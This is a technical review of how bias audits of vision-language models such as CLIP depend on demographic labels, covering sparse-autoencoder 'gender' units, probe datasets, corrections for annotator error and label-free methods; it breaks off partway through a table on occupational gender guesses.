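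The text-encoder version partly avoids this problem. An and colleagues chose its units using the gender labels on captions such as "A man holding a soccer ball in a field", which come from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. In the smaller CLIP model, these units reduced the skew more than the image units did, so the double use of FairFace cannot explain the whole improvement. But annotators also wrote these captions from photographs, and *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) cites evidence that COCO's annotations reflect the annotators' stereotypes.

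### Do the "gender" units affect gender bias?

The random-unit control raises a more basic doubt about the image encoder. When the autoencoder's output fully replaced CLIP's vectors, the gender units barely beat random ones (10.5 compared with 10.6). The headline results used a blend of 60% autoencoder output and 40% original vector, and the difference was again tiny (13.9 compared with 14.1). Another table in the paper gives 18.8 for CLIP without the autoencoder. If the two tables used the same queries, random units also produced about 4.7 of the 4.9 points of improvement.

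Switching off the "age" units with full replacement lowered gender skew to 9.2, further than the "gender" units did. In a separate test in An and colleagues' supplement, switching off gender, age or race units lowered gender skew by nearly the same amount (8.0%, 8.1% and 7.9% respectively). Their explanation is that age and gender are correlated in FairFace, where some age groups contain many more people of one gender, and that 40% of the 25 age units lean towards one gender. This could explain why age units affect gender bias, but not why the gender units did barely better than random ones.

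The other names have more support. Switching off the "race" units lowered racial skew to 43.5, compared with 57.6 when random units were switched off, and the "age" units also clearly outperformed random ones on age. In the text encoder, An and colleagues report that the gender units reduced gender bias and barely affected other attributes. Only gender in the image encoder gave a weak result, and the gender labels are probably the most consistent of the three. So even good labels can produce a well-named unit that has little influence on the output.

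Switching off the units also leaves most of the gender information in place. In the supplement, a classifier predicted FairFace's gender labels with 95.9% accuracy from CLIP's original vectors, 95.2% from the 60% blend, and 92.7% after full replacement. For race, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 62.6% after full replacement. An and colleagues conclude that the remaining information is in different units for different images. The name "female neuron" is therefore misleading if it is taken to mean the place where CLIP stores gender.

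### The reply from PATA and PAIRS

An and colleagues address the worry about FairFace by testing DeBiasLens on two other image collections, PATA and PAIRS. The bias score, averaged over four kinds of query in each collection, was 18.16 for the original CLIP, 14.53 with Berg and colleagues' method, and 12.14 with DeBiasLens. DeBiasLens lowered seven of the eight scores, but the score for activities in PATA rose from 10.2 to 11.9. An and colleagues conclude in the supplement that the units "represent a universal demographic concept, not overfitted by FairFace".

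The result is good evidence that the method works on other pictures, but not that it works with another kind of label, because the labels in both PATA and FairFace record how people look to others. *DeAR* (Seth, Hemani and Agarwal, 2023) introduced PATA, a set of 4,934 web images in 24 kinds of scene, with the backgrounds and activities that FairFace's cropped faces lack. Seth, Hemani and Agarwal labelled people with one of two genders, one of five races, and one of two age groups. They call these attributes "visually discernible" and give each image a single true label for each.

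PAIRS contains 200 pictures that Fraser and Kiritchenko generated with Midjourney, an image generator. Each of its 50 scenes has four versions, showing a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. The prompts set the gender and race, and the researchers checked by hand that the four pictures were otherwise very similar, which helps rule out the background as an explanation. But a prompt such as "a photo portrait of a Black woman cooking dinner" doesn't specify what a woman looks like, so her appearance, including her hair, comes from Midjourney. The people pictured aren't real and have no gender identity, and Fraser and Kiritchenko state that they rely on visual cues of gender and do not address identity.

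A unit for long hair could therefore pass both tests if women in the pictures usually have longer hair than men. The tests support the claim that the units follow visible features that recur across collections, but not the word "universal" if it includes how people describe themselves. They also lack a random-unit control, so some of the improvement may again come from passing vectors through the autoencoder.

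The same limit applies to the results for question-answering models. DeBiasLens reduced gender disparities in the answers of one such model, InternVL2, by 40 to 50%. Disparity here means the share of questions for which the model's rate of "yes" answers differs significantly between pictures labelled male and pictures labelled female. The 5,000 test pictures come from four collections, including FairFace, MIAP and PATA, whose annotators all judged by appearance.

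### Swapping the labelled images

An and colleagues also tested how much the choice of labelled images matters. They edited synthetic pictures so that each showed one person who was "male", "female", "old" or "young", checked the results by eye, and used them in place of FairFace. One version, SB-Syn, kept the background, and another, SB-Syn-Crop, zoomed in on the face. Each version had only a few hundred pictures.

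They scored the swaps on SBBench, a set of questions that cannot be answered from their pictures, so the correct response is "cannot be determined". An advantage over Max Skew is that this score does not depend on an annotator's judgement of the gender or age of the person in the picture, because the correct response is the same for everyone.

The table shows the percentage of InternVL2's answers that were correct with the 60% blend. The main paper gives the results for switching off gender units, and the supplement gives those for age units.

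| Autoencoder trained on | Units chosen with | Gender questions, gender units off | Gender questions, age units off | Age questions, gender units off | Age questions, age units off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | None | 83.83 | 83.83 | 43.11 | 43.11 |
| SB-Syn | SB-Syn | 84.32 | 84.84 | 44.59 | 45.30 |
| FairFace | SB-Syn | 86.32 | 84.64 | 47.17 | 45.55 |
| FairFace | SB-Syn-Crop | 86.49 | 84.74 | 47.21 | 44.77 |
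| FairFace | FairFace | 86.68 | 86.60 | 47.52 | 47.52 |

For gender units, the images used to train the autoencoder mattered more than the labelled images used to choose the units. With units chosen from SB-Syn, training the autoencoder on FairFace instead of SB-Syn added 2.0 points on gender questions. Choosing the units with FairFace as well added only another 0.4 points. This is some evidence that a "gender" unit does not depend heavily on one particular set of labels, but it is limited because people judged all three sets by appearance and the table has no random-unit control.

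The last row is odd because the results for gender units and age units are nearly identical. An and colleagues report them in separate tables, each with eight results for units chosen with FairFace, covering two strengths of blending and two ways of scoring the answers. Seven of the eight results match to two decimal places, and the eighth differs by 0.08 points. When An and colleagues chose the units with other images, the gender and age results differed by up to 3.15 points.

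The gender units and age units selected with FairFace may have the same effect, in which case their names do not describe different roles in this test. But the results match so closely that it seems more likely the same ones were put in both tables by mistake. Either way, the FairFace rows cannot show how gender units differ from age units. They also cannot show that FairFace is a better source of labels for age units than SB-Syn, though its gain of about two points on both kinds of question would otherwise be the most striking result in the supplement.

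In the remaining rows, the units' names also fail to match their effects. When An and colleagues trained on FairFace but chose the units with SB-Syn, switching off gender units improved answers to age questions more than switching off age units did (47.17 versus 45.55). They acknowledge that the units are less specific in question-answering models than in CLIP.

### How the probe dataset changes a name

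In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed that explanations depend on the probe dataset, the labelled images used to decide what a feature responds to. They explained one scene classifier twice, using two datasets with labelled objects, ADE20k and Pascal. They named 123 neurons with Network Dissection, and 60 of them got very different names from the two datasets. One neuron was named "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

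Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the name from one collection usually scored below the method's cut-off on the other, which counts against the possibility that both names were right because the neuron responds to two unrelated things. They suspect this is because the collections' contents differ. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

They also trained concept activation vectors for 32 objects on each collection. The vectors classified their objects well, but the two vectors for the same object pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of about 0.08. An auditor who fitted a "female" vector on each of two face collections might likewise get two accurate classifiers with quite different directions. The study did not test this, since its concepts were only objects and their parts. Like An and colleagues' swaps, it also changed the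 images and labels together, so neither study isolates the effect of the labels. To isolate it, a researcher would have to keep the photographs fixed and replace only the annotators' answers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. That advice is hard to follow for CLIP, which was trained on web images of all kinds, while FairFace contains only cropped faces.

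Later work explains how a probe can recognise a concept accurately without representing it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse" and collected 50 images without horses that the probe wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe to separate these images from other images without horses. Although its training images contained no horses, the second probe could still pick out pictures of horses, presumably from things that often appear with them.

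Over 148 concepts, the second kind of probe was right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that ordinary probes also rely heavily on cues that merely accompany the concept. Their concepts were objects, so the figures do not transfer to gender, but the method would. An auditor could collect men whom a "female" probe misclassifies, train a second probe on them, and see how well it recognises women. If it did well, the original probe would be relying on something those men share with women, such as long hair.

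### Why more images do not fix a wrong name

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out what the size of a probe dataset can guarantee, which bears on whether an auditor could escape the problem by using a larger one. They treat naming as machine learning in reverse, because researchers look for the label that best matches a given unit, whereas in ordinary training they look for a model that matches given labels.

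Suppose the auditor measures the match by accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the label agree. With $n$ randomly drawn images and $|C|$ candidate names, the measured accuracy of every name is within

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 images, 1,000 names and 95% confidence, $r$ is 2.3 percentage points.

But "true value" here means the accuracy the auditor would measure on unlimited images labelled by the same source. In the hair example, the hair unit agrees with the annotators on 100% of the images, and the unit for self-reported women on 88%. A million more images labelled by the same annotators would only make the auditor more certain that the hair unit should be named "female".

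Yan and colleagues also propose a test of whether a unit's name is stable. The auditor draws a new dataset of the same size from the original images, allowing repeats, and names the unit again. The researchers did this 100 times for each unit and kept the most frequent names until these covered at least 95 of the runs. The fewer names they kept, the more stable the unit's name. The test reveals names that depend on a few unusual images. But each image keeps its label in every run, so a name that rests on a habit the annotators share would still look stable.

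Their analysis is more useful for small groups, where the number of images is a real obstacle. Another measure of the match, AUROC, is the chance that a unit is more active for a random image with the label than for a random image without it, so 0.5 means no relationship. If a share $\rho$ of the images has the label, the margin of error for a single name is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

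Only 55 of the 25,416 FACET images in Yasser and colleagues' audit had the label for non-binary people. With so few, the worst-case margin of error on a unit's AUROC is 0.18 at 95% confidence, so a unit that measures 0.65 might have no relationship to the label. Real errors are often smaller, but an auditor would need many more images with that label to name a unit with confidence.

### Which steps depend on the labels

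The units need not depend on the annotators. If FairFace's workers had given every face a different label, an autoencoder trained on the same photographs would have learned the same units. The labels influence training only indirectly, through the balancing of FairFace. The units still contain demographic information. In An and colleagues' slides, the cosine similarity between two faces with the same gender, race and age labels is higher than between two random faces, by 0.14 in CLIP's vectors and 0.24 in the autoencoder's.

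Choosing which unit to ablate depends on the labels, but a test such as SBBench can score the resulting change in the model's answers without labelling anyone.

A feature's name depends entirely on the annotators' labels. In DeBiasLens, "female" means that a unit is active on at least 90% of the faces that FairFace's workers labelled female and on fewer than 90% of those they labelled male. An auditor can defend that description, but the evidence does not show that the unit represents women. Max Skew also depends on the labels, so a good score does not independently confirm the name.

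Changing only the labels used for scoring would not reveal that a unit has the wrong name. In the hair example, scoring with self-reports would still show the gap falling from 15.2 points to zero when the hair unit is switched off. To discover the wrong name, the auditor would have to repeat the selection with self-reports. The hair unit would then no longer qualify, because it is active on just 88% of the women.

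## Can an audit correct for disputed labels, or do without them?

Most image collections contain no self-reported demographic labels, so an auditor usually can't choose the units again with better labels. But an auditor who knows roughly how often the existing labels are wrong may be able to correct the result by arithmetic. Researchers who study lending and hiring have worked on this problem for years because they too often have to infer people's race or gender.

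### Correcting for known error rates

Let $\alpha$ be the share of people labelled female who describe themselves as men, and $\beta$ the share of people labelled male who describe themselves as women. In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) treat each labelled group as a random mixture, so that mislabelled men are typical men and mislabelled women are typical women. If a model recommends a share $r_w$ of women and $r_m$ of men for an interview, it recommends $(1-\alpha)r_w+\alpha r_m$ of the people labelled female and $\beta r_w+(1-\beta)r_m$ of those labelled male. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives

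$$\text{measured gap}=(1-\alpha-\beta)\,(r_m-r_w)$$

The auditor can therefore recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by $1-\alpha-\beta$. In the hair-length example, both error rates are 12%, so the divisor is 0.76. Dividing the measured gap of 15.2 percentage points by 0.76 gives 20 points, which is the gap by self-report.

The correction divides by 0.76, which also makes the margin of error 1.32 times as large, so the auditor needs about 73% more images for the same precision. If $\alpha+\beta=1$, the labels contain no information about gender, and no correction is possible. To test for equality of opportunity, the auditor needs separate error rates for the people who deserved a positive decision.

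The assumption of a random mixture is safest when someone added the errors on purpose. Lamy and colleagues suggest that a dataset's owner could flip some labels at random to protect people's privacy, then publish the flip rate so that others can correct for it. Annotators don't make errors at random. In the hair-length example, they mislabel exactly the women with short hair and the men with long hair.

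If the model also responds to hair, the correction moves the estimate further from the gap by self-report, which is 15.2 points. The measured gap is then 20 points, and dividing it by 0.76 gives 26.3.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in US lending. Lenders cannot require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state their race, so regulators have inferred it from surnames and addresses. In the paper's example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood finds a gap of 100 points.

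Chen and colleagues propose giving each person a weight for each group instead of a single label. Each person in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of the advantaged group and 0.3 of a member of the other, which gives the correct gap of 40 points in this example. The method is correct if group membership is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same weights. A second example breaks this condition because the lender favours disadvantaged applicants within each neighbourhood. The true gap there is 10 points, but single labels give 46 and the weights give 18.4.

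An auditor of photographs could count each person labelled female as 0.88 of a woman and 0.12 of a man. In the hair-length example, this is the same as multiplying the measured gap by 0.76:

| The model responds to | Gap with annotators' labels | Divided by 0.76 | Multiplied by 0.76 | Gap by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported gender | 15.2 | 20.0 | 11.6 | 20.0 |
| Hair length | 20.0 | 26.3 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

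Each correction is exactly right in one case and increases the error in the other, and the auditor can't tell which case applies from the annotators' labels alone. The auditor could find out by asking some of the pictured people their gender. If the model responds to hair, women make up 88% of the people labelled female, whether or not the model recommended them. If it responds to gender, women make up 84% of the people labelled female whom it recommended and 92% of those it rejected. Detecting a difference that small would take several hundred self-reports.

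Uncorrected label errors also weaken methods for reducing bias. *FairSplit* (2026) presents a method that uses CelebA's demographic labels to train a fairer classifier. With 10% of the labels flipped at random, the remaining gap between groups was 28.3. With 30% flipped, it was 53.1, about the same as with 50% flipped (54.0), when the labels are pure noise. These errors were random, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when errors follow annotators' habits.

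Label errors can do more harm when they are more common in one group than another. *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) reports a simulation in which about 40% of the people labelled as minority were mislabelled, compared with about 10% of those labelled as majority. When the researchers tightened the fairness requirement, two methods that treated the labels as correct produced larger disparities, while methods that accounted for the errors produced smaller ones.

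### Reporting a range

An auditor who doesn't know how the errors relate to the model's decisions can still work out the smallest and largest gap that would fit the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) give the method in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. Among people with the same label, let $p$ be the share who are men and $q$ the share whom the model recommends. The share who are both must satisfy

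$$\max(0,\,p+q-1)\ \le\ P(\text{man and recommended})\ \le\ \min(p,\,q)$$

In the version of the hair-length example where the model recommended 250 of the 500 people labelled female and 350 of the 500 labelled male, the group labelled male contains 440 men and 60 women. The model recommended between 290 and 350 of those men, depending on how many of the 60 women it recommended. The other group contains 60 men, and the model may have recommended anywhere from none to all of them. In total, it recommended between 290 and 410 of the 500 men. Since it recommended 600 people, it recommended between 190 and 310 of the 500 women, and the gap is between 4 points in women's favour and 44 points in men's.

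That range includes zero, so the auditor can't be sure that the model favours men. If only 2% of each labelled group were mislabelled, the range would be 16 to 24 points. At 10%, it would be 0 to 40 points.

The calculation requires a label error rate. A FairFace auditor doesn't have one, but can repeat the calculation for several assumed rates. In this example, the auditor would only have to argue that fewer than 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, which is easier to defend for gender than for a category such as Latino.

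Kallus and colleagues tested the method on a set of 14,903 US mortgage applications for which they could calculate the true racial disparities from self-reported race. They hid the self-reports and used each applicant's county, income or both as a substitute. The ranges always contained the true disparity in approval rates but were too wide to rule out a disparity of zero. Using income as well as county helped little.

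Better substitutes narrowed the ranges in a second test, in which an algorithm chose doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,891 patients. Using gene variants closely related to both race and the right dose made the ranges narrow enough to give clear evidence about racial disparities in the algorithm's accuracy.

*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) combines separate datasets in a similar way. Its ranges consistently contained the true values, and the average of the possible values came close to the truth. Such an average can still mislead. In the hair-length example, the midpoint of the range from −4 to 44 is 20, the same as the measured gap, while the gap by self-report is 15.2.

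### An error rate needs a right answer

These calculations all assume that each person has a true group. The person's own answer can serve as the truth in an audit of pronouns, but not in an audit of appearance, because correcting perceived labels with error rates measured against self-reports would make the result measure identity instead of appearance.

The problem is worse when people dispute the category itself, as they do with Latino. Someone who considers himself both White and Latino has no single correct label on FairFace's list, so nobody can measure how often the annotators mislabelled such people. The two-group formula also leaves out non-binary people. An auditor could extend it to three groups, but would then need error rates for a group with very few labelled images.

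*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) tests software that detects deepfakes. It estimates that 2% of the demographic labels are wrong, though it also notes that nobody can verify the demographic group of a generated face. A generated face has no race or gender of its own, so the 2% can only describe how well the labels match the pictures or one another.

Lamy and colleagues point to several algorithms that estimate error rates from the faulty data alone. These could find labels that fit the photographs badly. But in the hair-length example, the labels follow a visible feature perfectly, so such an algorithm would probably estimate that none are wrong.

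### Keeping the votes

If the audit concerns how people look to others, the auditor can keep every annotator's vote instead of searching for a true label. A face that 60% of annotators would call Latino and 40% would call White then counts as 0.6 Latino and 0.4 White. Chen and colleagues use the same weights to estimate a hidden fact about the person, but here the weights describe how annotators see the face.

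This requires more votes per face because a few votes give a poor estimate of the share. With three annotators, the standard error for that face is 28 percentage points, and with ten it is 15. Errors on individual faces partly cancel out across a large dataset, so estimating an overall gap between groups takes fewer votes per face than estimating the share for one face. Ten votes for each face in FairFace would still require more than a million judgements.

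More votes also can't reveal a habit that all the annotators share. To look for such habits, researchers need to know who the annotators were, but that information is rarely available. *A View From Somewhere* (Andrews, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) cites a review of 113 computer-vision publications, only five of which gave any demographic information about annotators.

### Repeating the audit with different labels

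An auditor can also run the same audit with several sets of labels and report all the results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) recommend this in *One Model Many Scores*, using a method from psychology called multiverse analysis. The researcher lists every decision that could reasonably have gone another way, then repeats the analysis for each combination of options.

Their example is a model that predicts from US census data whether someone has public health insurance. They could compare each racial group separately or the majority with everyone else, keep small groups or drop them, and test on the full population or on one of six subsets. These choices give 2 × 2 × 7, or 28, ways to evaluate one model. Its fairness scores varied so much that a dishonest developer could make a discriminatory model look fair just by choosing the evaluation.

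In an audit of internal features, the auditor would name the units and score the bias again with each set of labels. This takes little extra computing, but it is hard to get several sets of labels for the same photographs, and the sets have to differ in what they record. The three sets that An and colleagues used to choose "gender" units all recorded appearance, so agreement between them wouldn't show that a unit would keep its name with self-reported labels. Another set of labels could also give a result outside the range the auditor found, so that range isn't a bound.

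### Continuous traits

Some researchers replace demographic categories with scales. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) treat ethnicity as a continuous variable when choosing training data for face recognition. Two people with the same ethnic label can contribute unequally to a dataset's balance, so equal numbers per label don't guarantee balance. The researchers trained more than 65 models, and balancing the data by the continuous measure consistently gave better results than balancing it by category.

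Andrews and colleagues went further and never asked annotators to name a category. They showed people three faces at a time and asked which looked least like the other two. In total, 1,645 annotators made 638,180 such judgements about 4,921 faces. The researchers then trained a network to describe each face $i$ with a list of non-negative numbers, such that the probability of choosing face $k$ as the odd one out rises with the similarity of the other two:

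$$p(k)\propto e^{\,\text{sim}(i,j)}$$

The trained network used 22 dimensions and correctly predicted 61.9% of judgements not used in training, compared with 33% for guessing. People often disagree about these choices, so even a perfect predictor could not score much higher. On another set of 1,000 triplets, the upper limit was 65.5%.

Gender and race still appeared among the dimensions. Annotators described faces sorted along each dimension, and the dimensions corresponded to descriptions such as "male", "female", "black", "east asian" and "elderly". Others corresponded to facial hair, baldness and face width. This is good evidence that people use such categories when they compare faces, even if nobody asks them to.

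Eight of the 22 dimensions nearly duplicated another, with correlations above 0.9. Two others corresponded to smiling and neutral expressions, although annotators had been told to ignore expression.

Demographic labels also influenced which faces the annotators saw. Andrews and colleagues sorted a larger collection by gender, age and ethnicity to get a varied sample. The gender and age labels came from crowd workers, and the ethnicity labels from a model trained on FairFace.

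Their dataset does record who made each judgement and that person's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity. The researchers trained a version of the network that learns how much weight each annotator gives each dimension, and concluded that annotators' backgrounds influenced their judgements.

An auditor who uses a scale reports how a model's output changes along that scale, instead of reporting a gap between two groups. This avoids drawing an arbitrary boundary between the groups, but readers may find the result harder to interpret. It also fits poorly with discrimination law, which usually compares groups.

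### Asking people

Self-reports are the most direct source for an audit of identity, but they are hard to collect for existing web photographs because researchers would have to find and contact the people in them. Andrews and colleagues add that data protection law treats demographic attributes as personal information and limits their collection and use. Kallus and colleagues report that US health insurers also lack data on race for most members, because it is expensive to collect and some people fear discrimination if they answer.

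Such fears can also affect the answers. Lamy and colleagues mention survey respondents who conceal their group to avoid mistreatment. If the people most exposed to discrimination are the most likely to do this, errors in self-reports are related to the outcome too, and an auditor could underestimate a disparity even after asking everyone.

### Finding bias from a model's mistakes

The remaining option is to look for a bias without demographic labels. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*. They worked with ordinary image classifiers, not vision-language models, but it needs only activations and the correct answer for each image.

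One of their classifiers predicts whether a celebrity in CelebA has blond hair. The researchers trained it on pictures chosen so that hair colour and gender were strongly related, which made it more likely to use gender as a shortcut. The auditor has a separate set of images labelled for blond hair but not for gender.

First, the method cuts small patches from the images that the classifier calls blond and records the activations $A$ they produce in a late layer. It then looks for a few concept directions $W$ and amounts $U$, all non-negative, such that

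$$A\approx UW^{\top}$$

Because nothing is negative, each patch is a sum of concepts, with none cancelling another out. The researchers used ten concepts for each class.

Next, the method takes an image that the classifier got wrong and asks what change in the activations would help to correct the mistake. If $a$ is the image's activation vector and $L$ is the classifier's error, the method takes one step in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

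$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L$$

Here $d$ is the size of the step. The classifier stays the same. The method then checks which concepts are active in $a'$ but not in $a$, and the reverse.

Suppose the classifier has learned that blond people have long hair. If it calls a short-haired blond man "not blond", the step towards the right answer will probably add the long-hair concept, because his hair colour is already right. If it calls a dark-haired woman blond, the step will probably remove the long-hair concept. A concept that represents only blond colour should change less consistently.

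For each concept $k$, $E^{\text{FN}}_k$ is the share of missed blond people for whom the step adds the concept, minus the share for whom it removes it. $E^{\text{FP}}_k$ is the share of people wrongly called blond for whom the step removes the concept, minus the share for whom it adds it. The bias score is the average:

$$S_k=\tfrac12\big(E^{\text{FN}}_k+E^{\text{FP}}_k\big)$$

If the step adds long hair for a net 80% of the missed blond people and removes it for a net 60% of those wrongly called blond, the score is 0.7. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept that scores above 0.55 as a likely bias. They test whether the concept matters by subtracting it from the activations and running the classifier again.

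They also tried the method on Waterbirds, a set of pictures where water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. The table shows accuracy on the combination the classifier handled worst, such as blond men or water birds on land. The first three rows are averages of ten runs.

| Version of the classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.9 ± 1.5 | 43.4 ± 2.5 |
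| Concepts with high bias scores suppressed | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 53.8 ± 4.1 |
| Equally many random concepts suppressed | 43.7 ± 8.5 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |
| Group DRO, a training method that uses group labels | 91.4 | 88.9 |

Suppressing the concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. Overall accuracy on CelebA fell only from 95.3% to 94.9%. The Waterbirds result is clearly better than the random control. On CelebA, the random runs varied so much that the average advantage of 8.4 points over them could be due to chance.

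The last row gives a rough idea of how much performance drops without group labels. The comparison isn't exact, because Group DRO also retrains the whole classifier, and its Waterbirds figure comes from a larger network.

The method can also make a classifier worse. On a set of coloured digits, where the classifier had learned to rely on colour, suppressing the concepts the method found lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 23.0%. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape were so entangled that removing one damaged the other. The method also needs many misclassified images, so it works poorly on a classifier that makes few mistakes.

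### Did the method find gender?

On Waterbirds, the concepts with high bias scores mostly showed backgrounds such as bamboo or waves. On CelebA, the high-scoring concepts matched the gender labels poorly. Vitry and colleagues measured the match with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for two unrelated yes-or-no variables and 1 for two that always agree. The high-scoring concepts averaged 0.163, compared with 0.124 for other concepts, and none exceeded 0.4.

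Poor gender labels can't explain this, because CelebA's gender labels are fairly accurate. Instead, the method may have failed to find gender. Vitry and colleagues say that gender in these pictures is spread over the whole face, so a method that analyses small patches can't capture it as one direction. They also mention that the classes are very unequal in size.

The other explanation is that the classifier relies on something narrower than gender. The highest-scoring patches for "blond" show hair, and the researchers think the concept responds more to the hair's shape and length than to its colour. Other concepts involve lips, eye make-up, the hairline and dark backgrounds. Women and men in CelebA differ in such features on average, so a classifier could treat the two groups differently without a dedicated gender feature. An auditor who searched only for a "female" unit might miss all these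 cues.

This second explanation fits the gain in accuracy, but the low correlations are a problem for its simplest version. In the invented example, where 88% of women and 12% of men have long hair, a unit that detected long hair perfectly would have a correlation of 0.76 with self-reported gender. If hair length and gender are related nearly as closely in CelebA, a clean hair-length concept should have a correlation far above 0.163. The concepts therefore probably mix hair colour, hair shape and other things. Vitry and colleagues acknowledge that colour and shape appear on the same patches. The correlations may also understate the relationship, because they count a concept as present however weakly it is active.

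CelebA has no label for hair length, but an auditor could add one to a few hundred pictures and compare long-haired men with short-haired men. If the classifier wrongly labels the long-haired men blond more often, it uses hair length. If it treats the two groups of men alike but differently from women with the same hair, it uses something else related to gender. Until someone runs this test, it is plausible but unproven that the method found a real cue that the gender label misses.

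The search does not use gender labels, but the researchers needed them to calculate the correlations and the accuracy for blond men when they evaluated it. They also took the cut-off of 0.55 from Waterbirds and the coloured digits, where they already knew what the bias was. On CelebA, accuracy for the hair colour that the classifier recognised less well rose from 81.3% to 86.4%, and an auditor could report that improvement using only the hair labels.

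### ConceptScope

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) looks for bias in datasets instead of in a particular classifier's mistakes. Choi and Lim trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, without using ImageNet's labels. To analyse a class such as "sea turtle", they measure how well CLIP matches each picture to the class name with the part where a unit is active covered up, and then with only that part visible. They count a unit as a bias if it matters little for recognising the class but is unusually active in its pictures. For sea turtles, one such unit represents the beach.

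On CelebA, Choi and Lim used ConceptScope to retrieve the ten pictures with the strongest activity for each target bias, and every picture was correct. Two older methods also scored 100%, so this test doesn't show which method is best. On NICO++, a harder dataset, ConceptScope was right for 73 to 74% of the pictures, compared with 60 to 67% for the best older method.

ConceptScope also starts from patches, so the CelebA result makes it less likely that patches alone explain why Vitry and colleagues failed to find gender. However, CLIP's vector for one patch contains information from the rest of the picture. Finding ten clear examples is also much easier than matching the gender label across a whole dataset.

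ConceptScope uses labels at several later points. In a separate test, its units recognised CelebA's facial attributes with an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for descriptions written by a version of LLaVA. Choi and Lim used CelebA's own labels to pick the best unit for each attribute and to set its cut-off. ConceptScope also processes class names with CLIP's text encoder and uses GPT-4o to describe the units. In ImageNet, it found a bias linking "bridegroom" to an "East Asian cultural" context. The autoencoder supplied only a unit that is active for certain wedding pictures, so a person or another model had to decide that those pictures look East Asian.

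### BiasLens

BiasLens, which Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) present in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, replaces labelled examples with generated text. It works on language models, but an auditor could try the same idea on the text side of a vision-language model. For each concept, such as "doctor", "male" or "female", GPT-4o writes 150 sentences. The researchers fit concept directions that separate these sentences from random text. They then push the model's activations along those directions and use a sparse autoencoder to record what changes. This gives a vector $C$ for each concept, and the bias score is

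$$S=\big|\cos(C_{\text{doctor}},C_{\text{male}})-\cos(C_{\text{doctor}},C_{\text{female}})\big|$$

If the two cosines are 0.30 and 0.20, the score is 0.10. Because the formula takes the absolute value, the score alone doesn't show which gender the model associates with doctors.

Gao and colleagues compared BiasLens with tests of the models' outputs. On two versions of Google's Gemma 2, its rank correlation with one output measure was 0.94. On Meta's Llama 3.1, its correlation with another output measure was −0.94, so BiasLens ranked the concepts in almost the opposite order. Each correlation was calculated from only six concepts, so 0.94 means that the two rankings differed only in the order of one adjacent pair.

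The six concepts were topics in reviews, such as food and service, so these comparisons weren't about demographic groups either. The researchers measured whether a model associated each topic with positive or negative opinions. For gender and occupations, BiasLens had correlations of 0.42 to 0.79 with a measure based on a model's internal similarities, and 0.15 to 0.49 with one based on its word probabilities.

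An auditor can compute a BiasLens score without labeled photographs or a labeled test set, but still chooses "male" and "female" as the two ends of the comparison, and GPT-4o's sentences determine what those words mean. The gender comparisons also relied on WinoBias, a set of sentences its creators had already sorted into "he" and "she".

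## What do internal audits find that output-only tests miss?

An internal audit is worth the extra work only if it reveals something that the model's outputs do not. It might detect an association that doesn't show up in the model's answers, locate the part of the model that causes a known disparity, or predict how the model will behave in untested situations. Researchers have good evidence of hidden associations in a few open models, one fairly convincing case of locating a cause, and little evidence that internal measurements predict behaviour in new settings.

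### Female associations behind male answers

The evidence of hidden associations comes mainly from Marin-Llobet and colleagues. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 60 pictures of workers in each of 15 occupations, with the person's face missing or obscured. They then showed the pictures to four open question-answering models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2.5.

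When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA sometimes did. It described 80% of the delivery drivers as male and 27% of the hairdressers as female. The researchers then asked the models to guess "male" or "female" in one word. The table shows the percentage of male answers for seven of the occupations:

| Occupation | Women among US workers | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
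|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Florist | 66% | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Nurse | 87% | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
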